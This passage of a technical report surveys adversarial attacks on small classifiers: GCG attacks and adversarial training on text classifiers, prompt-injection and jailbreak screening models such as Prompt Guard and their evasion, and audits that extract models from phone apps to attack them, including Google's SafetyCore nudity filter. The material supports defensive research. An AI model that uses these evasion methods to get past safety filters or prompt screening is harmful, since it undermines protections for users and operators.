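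These results are noisy. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an earlier account of the same project, reports that random factors, such as the point in pretraining a classifier starts from, could outweigh a twofold and sometimes a tenfold difference in size.

### Adversarial training on added text

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. Each round had three steps:

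1. The code ran GCG against the current weights on 200 training texts and added the results to a pool.
2. It drew 1,000 texts, up to 800 of them from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and those with the highest loss. The rest were unaltered.
3. It updated the weights on these texts with their correct labels.

The attack used in training started at 8 GCG iterations and increased to 64. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for classifiers of every size. Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose. If the smallest spam filter keeps its 98% clean accuracy and attacks flip 5% of its correct answers, its robust accuracy is about 93%. No CIFAR-10 network comes close to 93% against perturbations of size 8/255, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually lowers clean accuracy.

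The most likely reason is that the attack is narrow. An image attack alters the pixels that the classifier uses as evidence, whereas adding ten tokens to the end of a message leaves the original text intact. A classifier can become robust by learning to ignore strange endings, and *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* suggests that larger models learn to do something like this.

Tests that placed the added text elsewhere in the message support this explanation. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the message, the large Pythia spam classifiers kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens went at the start, training against tokens added at the end did not reliably protect a classifier of any size. An attacker who holds the weights can try every position. Howe and colleagues did not test attackers who rephrase the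 message, so the 5% applies only to attacks like those in training. Lucas and colleagues found that protection also varied with how the malware was altered.

Training on a weaker attack, which tries random sets of tokens until one works, helped less. It lowered GCG's success rate against the small classifiers from above 95% to below 75%, and lowered it less against the large ones. The earlier account had found that only large models benefited, but it had tested with ten GCG iterations on models of up to 1 billion parameters.

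Filtering out gibberish cannot replace adversarial training. The BEAST attack builds an ending one token at a time, choosing tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. In only two of 21 sampled texts did it raise the peak of the usual measure of improbability, so no threshold could catch most of the attacks without also rejecting many ordinary texts.

### Who pays more, the attacker or the developer

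Large classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than small ones to reach the same robustness, but each round took far more computation. The largest Pythia classifier trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. Computation per round is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the largest still used about 130 times as much in total. Small classifiers therefore take less computation to make robust, which is an advantage when a program generates the attacks. If people have to write them, it matters more that large classifiers need fewer examples.

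Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after a given amount of adversarial training. When they plotted the attacker's computation against the developer's on logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so an attacker could offset a doubling of the developer's computation with less than a doubling of their own. With a slope of 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 4 times as much computation to offset 16 times as much training. The developer was at a greater disadvantage when the attack differed from the one used in training.

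Attacks on larger models required more computation, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large adversarially trained models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. A developer who has to ship a small classifier would not get this possible advantage.

Attacking a small classifier takes little compute in absolute terms. Howe and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. At that rate, a 128-iteration GCG attack on a 200-token email, with 128 candidates per iteration, needs about 50 trillion operations against the 7.6-million-parameter classifier. A graphics card that sustains a trillion operations a second would finish in under a minute, but would need about 22 hours for the same attack on the 11.6-billion-parameter classifier.

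### RETVec and misspelled words

GCG adds whole tokens, but spammers also misspell words. Most text classifiers look up each token in a fixed table, so a spelling such as "v1agra" breaks into unfamiliar pieces. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the table with a compact encoder that works on characters.

RETVec writes each character as a 24-digit binary number and uses up to 16 characters per word, which gives 384 zeros and ones. The letter "i" is 1101001 in binary and the digit "1" is 0110001, so replacing one with the other in "viagra" changes only three of the 384 values. A network of 230,000 parameters then compresses these values into 256 numbers. Bursztein and colleagues trained it on 157 languages to give similar outputs for a word and a copy of it with up to four typos. The typos are random, so this is not adversarial training.

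The RETVec paper reports attacks on a small transformer that sorts news articles into four topics, using three published methods that misspell words. The attacks succeeded 71.3% of the time with SentencePiece, a common token-based method, and 44.8% of the time with RETVec, which encodes characters in binary and passes them through a network trained on typos. RETVec's accuracy on clean text was also about four points higher. With the binary code alone, the attacks succeeded 45.6% of the time, so nearly all the gain in robustness came from the encoding rather than the training on typos. Inserting or deleting a letter shifts every later character, and deletion remained the hardest kind of typo for RETVec.

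A SentencePiece embedding table has about 8 million parameters, and the transformer has about 3 million, judging by its layer sizes. Switching to RETVec therefore also shrinks the classifier, from about 11 million parameters to under 3.5 million. Google provides versions of RETVec for phones and web browsers.

Google replaced the encoder in Gmail's spam filter with RETVec and reported that detection improved by 38%, false positives fell by 19.4%, and the model used 83% less time on the company's AI chips. Bursztein and colleagues explain that the 38% is the share of spam missed by the earlier filter that RETVec caught, in a test on internal data at a false-positive rate of 0.8%. They report that this raised the detection rate by about 0.51 percentage points, so the earlier filter must have missed about 1.3% of spam and the new one about 0.8%.

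Gmail's filter runs on Google's servers, and the spam in the test came from people who could not compute gradients through it, so this was not a test against an attacker with the weights.

### Small classifiers that screen prompts

Applications built on large language models often read emails, web pages or files from strangers. These can contain prompt injections, instructions that the model may follow as though its user had written them. Users may also try jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Many developers put a small classifier in front of the large model to screen for both. The first version of one such classifier, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, has about 4.5 million downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

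Its successor comes in two sizes, 86 million and 22 million parameters, and even the smaller is nearly twice this report's limit for a small network. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the training data mix harmless text with known attacks, artificial injections and attacks that testers found against earlier versions. Meta also changed how the models split text into tokens, to resist tricks such as extra spaces and broken-up words, and added a loss penalty that reduces false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text. The documentation does not mention training against gradient-based attacks.

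The table shows Meta's own results. AgentDojo is a public test of AI agents under attack, and the figures are for a threshold that lowers the agent's usefulness by 3%.

| Model | Jailbreaks detected at 1% false positives, English | Attacks prevented on AgentDojo | Time per text on a data-centre card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1, 86 million | 21.2% | 67.6% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million | 97.5% | 81.2% | 92.4 ms |
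| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million | 88.7% | 78.4% | 19.3 ms |

Better training raised detection by 76 points without adding parameters. At the same false-positive rate, the 22-million-parameter version misses more than four times as many jailbreaks as the larger version. Meta recommends the smaller one for English text when computing resources are limited.

SecureLayer7, a security company, offers a smaller detector that takes up about 14 megabytes in 8-bit form and runs on an ordinary processor in a few milliseconds, according to its *promptpurify model card*. At one byte per weight, the detector has at most about 14 million parameters.

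Developers' headline figures often apply only to text like their own test data. NeuralTrust's *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026) detected 99.4% of attacks in the company's own test set, but wrongly flagged between 34% and 83% of harmless prompts in three outside collections. For *unplug tiny v1*, the developer reports a detection rate of 94.4% on its core test and 61.9% on subtler injections of an unfamiliar kind.

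Meta warns that adversaries may design attacks specifically to evade its models, and anyone who downloads the weights can test such attacks in private. Independent researchers have found, for example in *WARD* (2026), that detection falls sharply when attackers target the screening classifier itself. Meta still considers the first version worth deploying because less motivated attackers tend to reuse well-known phrases, and more motivated ones must fool two models at once.

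### Size in text and in images

Adversarially trained image networks get steadily more robust with size, according to the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues. With text classifiers, the attack used in adversarial training succeeded at nearly the same low rate against models of all sizes after training. The larger models were more robust mainly when the attack placed its added text in a different position than in training.

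The text and image experiments differed in more than the type of data. The text classifiers chose between two answers and started from models pretrained on 300 billion tokens, while most of the image networks learned ten classes from random weights. The text attack was also much more restricted. If it could rewrite the whole message, it would be closer to an image attack, and the size effect might look more like the one in images.

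Results for prompt screening give even less reason to expect that a larger classifier is safer. The software vendor StackOne trained several detectors on about 9,000 examples and tested them on a public benchmark of 537 cases. It reports scores of about 80 for models with 22 to 33 million parameters and below 50 for models with 110 million, and it attributes the larger models' low scores to memorisation.

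Much larger safety filters follow a similar pattern. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares two sizes of Google's ShieldGemma and of Meta's LlamaGuard. The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma classified 62.4% of prompts correctly and the 9-billion one 54.7%. For LlamaGuard, the 1-billion version scored 59.9% and the 8-billion version 48.4%. All ten filters in the study were less accurate on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 from public benchmarks, by 6 to 57 percentage points. The filter with the highest overall accuracy dropped the most, so a high score on public prompts is poor evidence of how a filter will handle an attack written after its release.

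## Audits of classifiers shipped in apps, browsers and vehicles

The experiments so far mostly assume that an attacker has a classifier's weights and can compute gradients through them. Several research teams have checked this assumption on real products by collecting apps in bulk, extracting the models inside them and attacking some of the models. Others have attacked single security products, such as a browser's phishing filter.

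### How often researchers can copy a shipped model

Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, studied how well mobile apps protect their models. Many apps did not protect their models at all, and the team recovered models from most of those that did. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, Sun's team searched unpacked apps for model files and copied decrypted models from memory.

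Later audits looked at more apps. Huang, Hu and Chen (*Robustness of on-device Models*, 2021), Huang and Chen (*Smart App Attack*, 2022), and Zhou, Gao and colleagues (*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, 2024) each searched Android apps for models in TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones. Hu, Huang and colleagues (*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, 2023) searched iPhone apps for models in 15 formats.

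| Study | Apps collected | Apps with a readable model | Models extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021 | 62,822 Android | 101 | 267 |
| Huang and Chen, 2022 | 63,112 Android | 394 | 1,345 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024 | 173,905 Android | 244 | 244 |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | 2,907 iPhone | 334 | 1,883 |

The iPhone share is higher partly because Hu and colleagues chose many of their apps because they had features that usually need a model, such as text recognition. Three of the four teams ran each extracted model on random inputs to check that the copy was complete.

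These counts cover only models that the researchers could open, so we can't calculate from them what share of all shipped models an attacker could copy. Zhou and colleagues found TensorFlow code in 674 apps but extracted only 244 models. The other apps may encrypt their models, download them later or not use any. Hu and colleagues give a rough idea of how common protection is. They traced 226 models from iPhone apps to the Android versions of the same apps, where 24 of them had extra protection, such as scrambling. Huang and colleagues report that THEMIS, a watermarking tool that has to read a model and rewrite some of its weights, worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google's store. Most of the failures came from apps that resist repackaging or decrypt their models in an unfamiliar way.

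The iPhone models average 0.45 megabytes, which is about 450,000 parameters at one byte per weight or about 110,000 at four bytes. Many of them retouch photographs instead of classifying them, but their average size suggests that the results for tiny networks apply to many real products.

### From a copied file to a white-box attack

The software that runs TensorFlow Lite files cannot compute gradients, so Zhou and colleagues tried to convert their 244 models to PyTorch, which can. Existing tools converted only 16, often failing on the operations that phone models use for 8-bit numbers. The team's own tool, REOM, replaces these operations with floating-point equivalents and converted 226 models (92.6%). The other 18 contained custom or obsolete operations.

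For most models, the converted copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 0.1% of the output range. On nine image classifiers with suitable public test images, accuracy differed by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked these nine classifiers. They ran PGD on each classifier's converted copy, gave the altered images to the original classifier, and counted how many images it had classified correctly before but now got wrong. For comparison, they attacked a surrogate, a similar public model that they had retrained on their own data, as an attacker could do without gradients from the product itself. The table gives the success rates for three limits on the Euclidean length of the change to the image.

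| Classifier | Surrogate, limit 1.0 | Converted copy, limit 0.01 | Converted copy, limit 0.1 | Converted copy, limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 10.2% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| Plants | 41.4% | 72.3% | 80.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassava disease | 30.9% | 58.0% | 67.1% | 99.9% |
| Birds | 27.7% | 56.0% | 68.0% | 99.5% |
| Insects | 23.9% | 41.8% | 53.8% | 96.3% |
| Fruit | 4.0% | 2.9% | 28.1% | 99.6% |
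| Skin cancer | 3.0% | 1.9% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Plant disease | 2.0% | 0.8% | 14.8% | 100% |
| Sign language | 12.4% | 0.6% | 31.1% | 100% |

The paper's headline result is that white-box access raises the success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with changes a hundred times smaller. Those figures come from the ImageNet classifier alone and compare the surrogate at a limit of 1.0 with the converted copy at 0.01. For the last four classifiers in the table, the surrogate at 1.0 did better than the copy at 0.01. A comparison at the same limit is fairer and still strongly favours the attacker with the weights. At 1.0, the average success rate was 17% with a surrogate and 99% with the converted copy.

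The smallest limit is probably too small to matter in practice. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.01 can move only about six of them by one brightness level. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so most such changes would disappear when the attacker saved the picture. A change of length 1.0 can move about 65,000 values by one level, which an image file can store and a person would hardly notice.

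The attacker could also aim for a specific wrong label. At a limit of 1.0, attacks using the converted copies produced that label for 72% to nearly 100% of images, while attacks using the surrogates did so for at most 11%.

These results support the earlier argument about 8-bit networks. Most phone models use 8-bit numbers, and almost every image that Zhou and colleagues altered using the floating-point copies at the largest limit still fooled the original.

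We would expect attacks to succeed 96% to 100% of the time against networks without any adversarial training. The results therefore show how easily an attacker who holds the weights can fool an ordinary shipped classifier, but not how an adversarially trained one would have done in the same app.

### What a successful attack on an app means

The 2021 study by Huang and colleagues reports successful attacks on all ten apps it tested, but the apps misclassified only 23% of the altered images. The number of vulnerable apps is therefore a poor measure of how often an attack works on a particular image.

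That study took advantage of how often developers reuse models and did not use the apps' own weights to compute gradients. Of the 267 models it found, 182 were identical copies of Google's Mobile Vision models, and 52 of the other 85 shared more than 80% of their structure with a public pretrained model. An attacker can find the public model that a developer started from and alter images to fool it, and some of those images will also fool the app. This worked better when the two models were more similar.

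Huang and Chen improved the method by retraining the public model to imitate the app on one class at a time. They report successful attacks on 38 of 53 apps (71.7%), but the 53 were not a random sample. They started from 394 apps with readable models and left out the 280 that used only Google's Mobile Vision models. Of the remaining 114, they kept the 53 whose developers had adapted a public model, because the method needs one. The 38 apps are therefore a third of those with models other than Google's. The others are not necessarily safer, since REOM-style conversion doesn't require finding the public model a developer adapted.

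The 15 models on which the attack failed were not necessarily robust. In some cases the app did not include a file of class names, so the researchers could not choose a target. In others, such as prostate cancer recognition, they could not find enough images to retrain the public model. A better-equipped attacker would not have these problems.

Huang and Chen tested 50 altered images on each of the apps they describe in detail. Of these, 47 fooled a skin cancer app, 38 fooled a traffic-sign app and 28 fooled a banknote reader for people with impaired vision. The skin cancer app labelled an altered picture of a melanoma as healthy skin, and the banknote reader misclassified a 500-rupee note as a 2,000-rupee one.

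Apple's Core ML format is harder to attack because it does not expose the trained weights. Hu and colleagues got around this by finding the same model in the Android version of the app. They traced 226 pairs of iOS and Android versions and found 45 shared models. They attacked ten Core ML models through their Android counterparts, with an average success rate of 75%. Protecting a classifier on one platform therefore does little if the developer ships it unprotected on another. The sample was small, with 20 images per model, and three doctoral students judged whether the changes to the images were noticeable.

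In all these tests, the researchers chose the images that the apps classified, whereas users of a skin cancer app normally take their own photographs. An attacker could get a victim to run a modified app that alters the photographs, but that app could instead replace the classifier's answer, which adversarial training would not prevent.

This problem does not arise when the phone's owner is the attacker. One of the ten Core ML models detects nudity in a social app. If the app uses it to screen pictures before users post them, the person trying to get around the filter also chooses the picture.

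### Filters that judge other people's content

Phishing filters, ad blockers and filters for unwanted images are even more exposed. They classify content made by strangers, some of whom want to evade them and can study a copy of the filter on their own devices first.

Liang and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, studied the phishing filter that Google shipped in its Chrome browser. They worked out the filter's method, its features and most of its scoring rules, then modified real phishing pages, and the filter missed every page in their test. The result describes the 2016 filter, not the current one. Phishers, like spammers, can change their content freely as long as it still convinces victims.

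Tramèr and colleagues (2019), in *AdVersarial*, attacked ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. Publishers can easily get past a conventional blocker by changing a page's code, and developers hoped that disguising an advertisement's appearance would be harder. Tramèr and colleagues got altered advertisements past every detector they attacked. They also found attacks that make a blocker hide ordinary content, including one in which a user posts an altered picture on a social network and the blocker hides another person's post.

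Errors in both directions also matter for SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024. Google Messages uses its classifier to detect nudity in pictures, then blurs those pictures and shows a warning. The classifier runs on the phone, so the pictures don't have to go to Google.

Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, found SafetyCore's classifier in an unencrypted file. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and uses 8-bit weights. They converted it to a floating-point copy with REOM and saw no significant difference between the two models' outputs. They then used PGD on the copy to alter three harmless pictures, and Google Messages blurred all three on the receiving phone. They say the same method could keep an explicit picture from being blurred, but for ethical reasons they give no example.

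Guyomard and colleagues, who work for the security company Skyld AI, claim that an attacker could bypass the filter completely with any picture. This goes further than their evidence, because they give examples instead of a success rate. They also made the attack easier by resizing the pictures to the classifier's input size in advance and saving them without compression, because JPEG, the usual format for photographs, would remove part of the alteration. An attacker would have to make pictures that still work after any resizing or compression on the way to the victim.

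Still, the case closely matches the white-box threat, because the sender chooses the picture and Android devices all use the same model. Guyomard and colleagues add that a developer gains little by teaching the classifier to recognise particular altered pictures, because an attacker can make endless variants. They mention adversarial training as a common defence.

### Traffic signs in real vehicles

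Classifiers in vehicles are harder to copy than those in phones, and an attacker has to alter the physical traffic sign instead of a digital image of it. Earlier researchers had tested attacks using stickers and posters mainly on academic traffic-sign classifiers. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks of this kind on commercial systems in production vehicles.

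Some attacks worked reliably against a particular function of a particular system but often failed on others. Overall success was much lower than the earlier papers suggested. Wang and colleagues think an important reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the vehicle has passed the sign's position.

Suppose a camera takes 20 pictures of a stop sign as the vehicle approaches, and the system remembers the sign after one correct detection. If an altered sign fools the classifier in 90% of pictures and the errors are independent, the attack hides the sign from all 20 pictures only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The same memory helps an attacker who wants the system to see a sign that isn't there, because an attack that works in only 10% of pictures has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20. In practice, both effects are weaker because the sign and the light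 barely change between successive pictures, so the errors are not independent.

The study's low success rates do not show that the classifiers are robust to an attacker who holds the weights. The published attacks were built on research models, and Zhou and colleagues found that using the product's own weights instead of a surrogate raised average success from 17% to 99% at the same limit. The traffic-sign app that Huang and Chen attacked is also a poor comparison, since they altered digital images and did not have to make a physical sign that works in changing light and from different distances.

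### Which defences researchers and vendors describe

Huang and colleagues' survey of July 2026 covers four kinds of defence (obfuscation, authorisation, trusted hardware and watermarking), none of which involves robust training. The survey also lists the attacks that each defence addresses, and it lists adversarial examples only for software that hides a model's structure and weights.

Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, found the same gap in a review of 71 papers published between 2019 and 2025. About a third of the attack papers concern adversarial examples, but none of the defence papers do. Half of the defences protect the developer's intellectual property, but only a quarter of the attack papers cover threats to it. The gap exists partly because studies of robust training usually appear as general machine-learning research, even when the network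 is MobileNetV2, so a search for papers on mobile security can easily miss them.

Hiding a classifier's weights adds overhead to an app. Adversarial training does not, though it lowers clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues report that ModelObfuscator needs about 20% more working memory and adds between 3.2 and 59.8 megabytes to the app, while the average model on iPhones takes up 0.45 megabytes. DynaMO needs 28% more memory, and MMGuard, which ties a model to its app, adds about half a second to startup. The difference matters even more on microcontrollers, for which a 2024 survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found obfuscation too demanding and adversarial training feasible.

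The audits give similar advice to the surveys. Zhou and colleagues suggest splitting a model into several files or obfuscating it. Huang and Chen suggest encrypting the file of class names, using secure hardware, or letting several classifiers vote, each adapted from a different public model. Voting makes attacks through a public model harder, but an attacker who has all the classifiers can compute gradients through them together. Huang and Chen also say developers need to make adapted models more robust, but they don't test a way to do it.

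Vendors describe other measures. Microsoft has used monotonic models in Defender, Google trained RETVec on random typing errors, and Meta trained Prompt Guard on known attacks and attacks that testers had found. None of these accounts describes adversarial training of a classifier that the company then shipped to users' devices. This is only weak evidence that they don't use the method, since a vendor may use it without publishing it. The near-total success of the white-box attacks on Zhou and colleagues' nine classifiers is stronger evidence, but only about those nine.

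The way developers build these classifiers makes adversarial training less likely. Of the 56 adapted models in Huang and Chen's sample, 24 were image recognisers based on MobileNet. Their developers had started from public weights and retrained some or all of the layers, which takes little data or computation. A developer who wants robustness can't take this shortcut, because adversarially pretrained weights for small networks are not available. If someone published robust weights for a phone-sized network, apps built from them could inherit some of that robustness, just as apps now inherit a weakness from the weights they copy.

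An outside auditor can check a product without the vendor's help by extracting the classifier, converting it, and running AutoAttack at a standard budget, such as 4/255 for photographs. An ordinary network's robust accuracy would be close to zero, while Peng and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 25% on ImageNet. The auditor would also have to run every altered image on the original 8-bit model, so that rounding does not distort the result.

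## From robustness scores to an attacker's chance of success

An auditor who runs AutoAttack on a shipped classifier gets one percentage for each budget. This percentage predicts the failure rate only for an attacker who takes inputs at random, tries each one once, and stays within the auditor's budget. If the result is 50%, half of that attacker's attempts will fail.

### What a score of 50% counts

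Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the auditor's attack has searched for a harmful change within the budget. It is not the share of attack attempts that fail. At 50% robust accuracy, the classifier fails on half of the inputs, some of them without any attack, and it will fail on the same inputs on every device with the same weights. On the other half, the attack found no harmful change within that budget.

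A network can withstand most random changes to an image and still fail under attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) measured both for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A normally trained network kept its answer after 49.8% of random changes at a scale of 0.1, but its accuracy under PGD was zero. With one-step FGSM training, the figures were 88.9% and 0.01%. With PGD training, they were 95.3% and 45.8%. The random-change figures appear to cover only images that the network classifies correctly, since some exceed its clean accuracy.

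The paper's own training method gives less weight to the most extreme adversarial examples. Compared with PGD training, it raised the share of random changes at a scale of 0.2 that were harmless from 77.0% to 80.6%, but it lowered accuracy under PGD attack from 45.8% to 32.5%. That tradeoff may suit a camera that only has to cope with noise, but it is a bad one for a filter whose attackers have the weights.

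Robust accuracy is measured on a random sample of inputs, but an attacker can choose which inputs to use. A spammer with a copy of the filter can alter hundreds of messages offline and send only one that gets through. If it doesn't matter which message that is, the spammer's success rate is close to 100%, whether the filter's robust accuracy is 50% or 90%.

Other attackers need to get one particular message through and can prepare only k versions of it. Let R be the robust accuracy, and suppose each version has a chance of 1 − R of succeeding. If the outcomes are fully dependent, so that all versions succeed or all fail, the attacker's chance stays at 1 − R. If they are independent, the attacker fails only when every version fails, and the chance is

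1 − R^k

With R = 0.5, success therefore lies between 0.5 and 1 − 0.5^k, though it could be higher if one version tended to succeed where another failed. The third column below shows a mixed case, in which all versions share one outcome for 80% of messages and have independent outcomes for the rest.

| Versions | R = 0.5, fully dependent | R = 0.5, mixed | R = 0.5, independent | R = 0.9, independent |
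|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% | 75% | 19% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% | 97% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 99.9% | 65% |

Dependence between outcomes matters more here than the number of versions. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives some evidence about this dependence. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both small changes to every pixel and larger changes concentrated on fewer pixels. Its accuracy averaged 64.1% over the two kinds of change, and fell only to 61.1% when an attacker could choose the more effective kind for each image. If the outcomes had been independent, it would have fallen to about 41%. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that, for most images, the network is robust either to all the tested kinds of change or to none.

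An attacker therefore gains little by trying another method on the same picture and does better to start from a different one. The experiment does not cover several photographs of one object or several wordings of one message, which probably fall between these two cases.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter with two answers can fail in two directions, and robust accuracy adds the failures together. Let h be the share of harmful items in the test set, m the share of harmful items that an attacker can get past the filter, and b the share of harmless items that an attacker can get blocked. Both m and b include the mistakes that the filter makes without an attack. Then

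R = h · (1 − m) + (1 − h) · (1 − b)

Suppose half of the test items are harmful. An attacker can get 80% of the harmful items past one filter and cause it to block 20% of the benign ones. For a second filter, the two rates are reversed. Both filters have a robust accuracy of 50%, but a spammer would succeed four times as often against the first. The mix of test items can distort the score further. If only one item in ten is harmful, robust accuracy can be 90% even when an attacker can get every harmful item through.

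Developers should therefore report m and b separately, at the same threshold, along with the rate of false alarms on unaltered items. Lowering the threshold reduces m but increases b and ordinary false alarms. The size of b matters only if someone gains from having harmless items blocked. Malware authors rarely want harmless files blocked, but someone might want an ad blocker to hide another person's post. If nobody gains, the developer can alter only the harmful examples during adversarial training, which may keep a small network from using capacity on attacks that nobody will make.

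Robust accuracy can overstate the danger when a classifier has many classes, because most tests count any wrong label as a success for the attacker, including a confusion between two breeds of dog. An attacker who needs one specific label will succeed less often.

### How far adversarial training raises the smallest successful change

If an attacker can always find something that works, adversarial training can still make the required change larger. For an input x with correct class y, the smallest successful change has size

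r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

and r(x) is zero if the classifier is already wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs with r(x) greater than ε, so testing at several budgets shows how r is distributed. Minimum-norm attacks, such as AutoAttack's FAB, search for r directly, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes ensembles of such attacks for testing robustness.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give figures for phone-sized networks. They adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255 (two brightness levels) and tested them with 20-step PGD at one to five levels. The last column of the table is an estimate of the median r among correctly classified images, interpolated from their results.

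| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 2 levels | PGD, 4 levels | Median smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.6 million | 56.6% | 27.4% | 9.3% | 1.9 levels |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 58.5% | 30.0% | 11.7% | 2.1 levels |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 64.7% | 34.8% | 13.6% | 2.2 levels |
| ViT-Tiny/16, a transformer | 5.7 million | 59.9% | 26.0% | 7.5% | 1.8 levels |
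| NASNetLarge | 88.9 million | 63.5% | 38.3% | 19.0% | 2.6 levels |

These medians are upper limits, because a stronger attack might find smaller changes. Awad and colleagues do not give the same measurements for ordinarily trained networks, so the table alone does not show how much adversarial training helped.

Results on CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's undefended ResNet-8 to 7% with an average change of less than one level. The ResNet-18 student that Zi and colleagues trained with RSLAD kept 62% of its correct answers at eight levels, so its median r is above eight. Adversarial training therefore raised the smallest successful change on a typical small image from under one level to more than eight. The two networks also differ in size and design, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

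How much a larger r helps the defender depends on why the attacker keeps the change small. A change of two levels is hardly visible in a photograph, so an attacker who needs two levels instead of one loses almost nothing. For malware, the useful measure is the number of edits that leave the program working.

### Attacks outside the trained budget

Adversarial training protects much less against changes it did not include, such as larger changes of the same kind. In the table above, doubling the change from two levels to four cuts MobileNetV2's accuracy from 30.0% to 11.7%.

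Kinds of change that a network was not trained against can do more damage. Tramèr and Boneh trained the 3.3-million-parameter digit network of Mądry and colleagues against per-pixel changes of up to 0.3, and it reached 91.4% accuracy under that attack. When the attacker could also rotate each digit by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 0.2%. The accuracy of a much larger CIFAR-10 network, trained against per-pixel changes of up to 4/255, fell from 71.0% to 8.7% when the attacker could also rotate and shift the images in the same way, and to 16.4% when the attacker could instead concentrate the change on fewer pixels.

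The conflict is provably unavoidable for some data, as in a version of the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 reverses all the weak features, which lean towards the label by only 0.03 each, so a classifier that relies on them fails. An attacker who can change the features by a total of 2 can hardly affect the weak ones, which lean by 300 in total, but can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that relies on the strong feature fails. No classifier has an average error below one half over the two attacks.

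Training on several kinds of change at once raised accuracy to 83.8% on digits and 65.7% on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could use either pixel changes or rotations. However, an attacker who combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise in one image lowered accuracy to 62.6% and 56.0%, although each change was weaker than in training.

The digit network also shows how an audit can overestimate robustness. The network learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so changing them within the training budget has no effect on its output. Changing a few pixels by more than 0.3 does affect the network, but gradient-based attacks do not find such changes because the gradient at a black pixel is zero. When Tramèr and Boneh trained the network on three kinds of pixel change, it looked robust to gradient-based attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy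 to about half. An auditor of a small classifier with simple inputs should therefore include gradient-free attacks for every kind of change.

In the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against attacks that the developer did not foresee, such as simulated snow or warping. They scored accuracy as a percentage of that of a network trained against the same attack. Raising the per-pixel training budget from 4 to 32 levels increased the score against per-pixel attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average over six unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8. Raising the training budget can therefore make a classifier weaker against attacks it was not trained on.

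The later version, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, uses eight unforeseen attacks and all 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 8/255 had 38.9% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. It averaged 10.0% on the unforeseen attacks, compared with 1.6% for an ordinarily trained network. Even the 10.0% average overstates the network's robustness to an attacker who can choose among the eight. Its accuracy was 23.9% against a wood-grain pattern but only 0.7% against coloured polygons, so an attacker would use polygons.

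ResNet-50 is about twice the size of the largest networks considered small here. Lee and Chung's distilled ResNet-18 student also did much worse on attacks it had not been trained on, though that test used CIFAR-10 images.

### Robust models as a source of attacks on other models

A vendor may ship a small classifier to phones and run a larger one on its servers. An attacker can't compute gradients through the larger model but can alter an input to fool the small one, then send the altered input to both. Awad and colleagues found in December 2025 that such alterations transfer better when the small model is adversarially trained.

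Four small networks served as sources: DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny/16. The targets were eight other architectures, most of them much larger. Every network had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The attack, MIG, averages gradients over 20 copies of the image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness, and carries momentum from one step to the next. It could change each colour value by up to 16 levels. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The MobileNetV2 rows and the clean figures are averaged from the individual results.

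| Source of the altered images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 78.3% | 64.3% |
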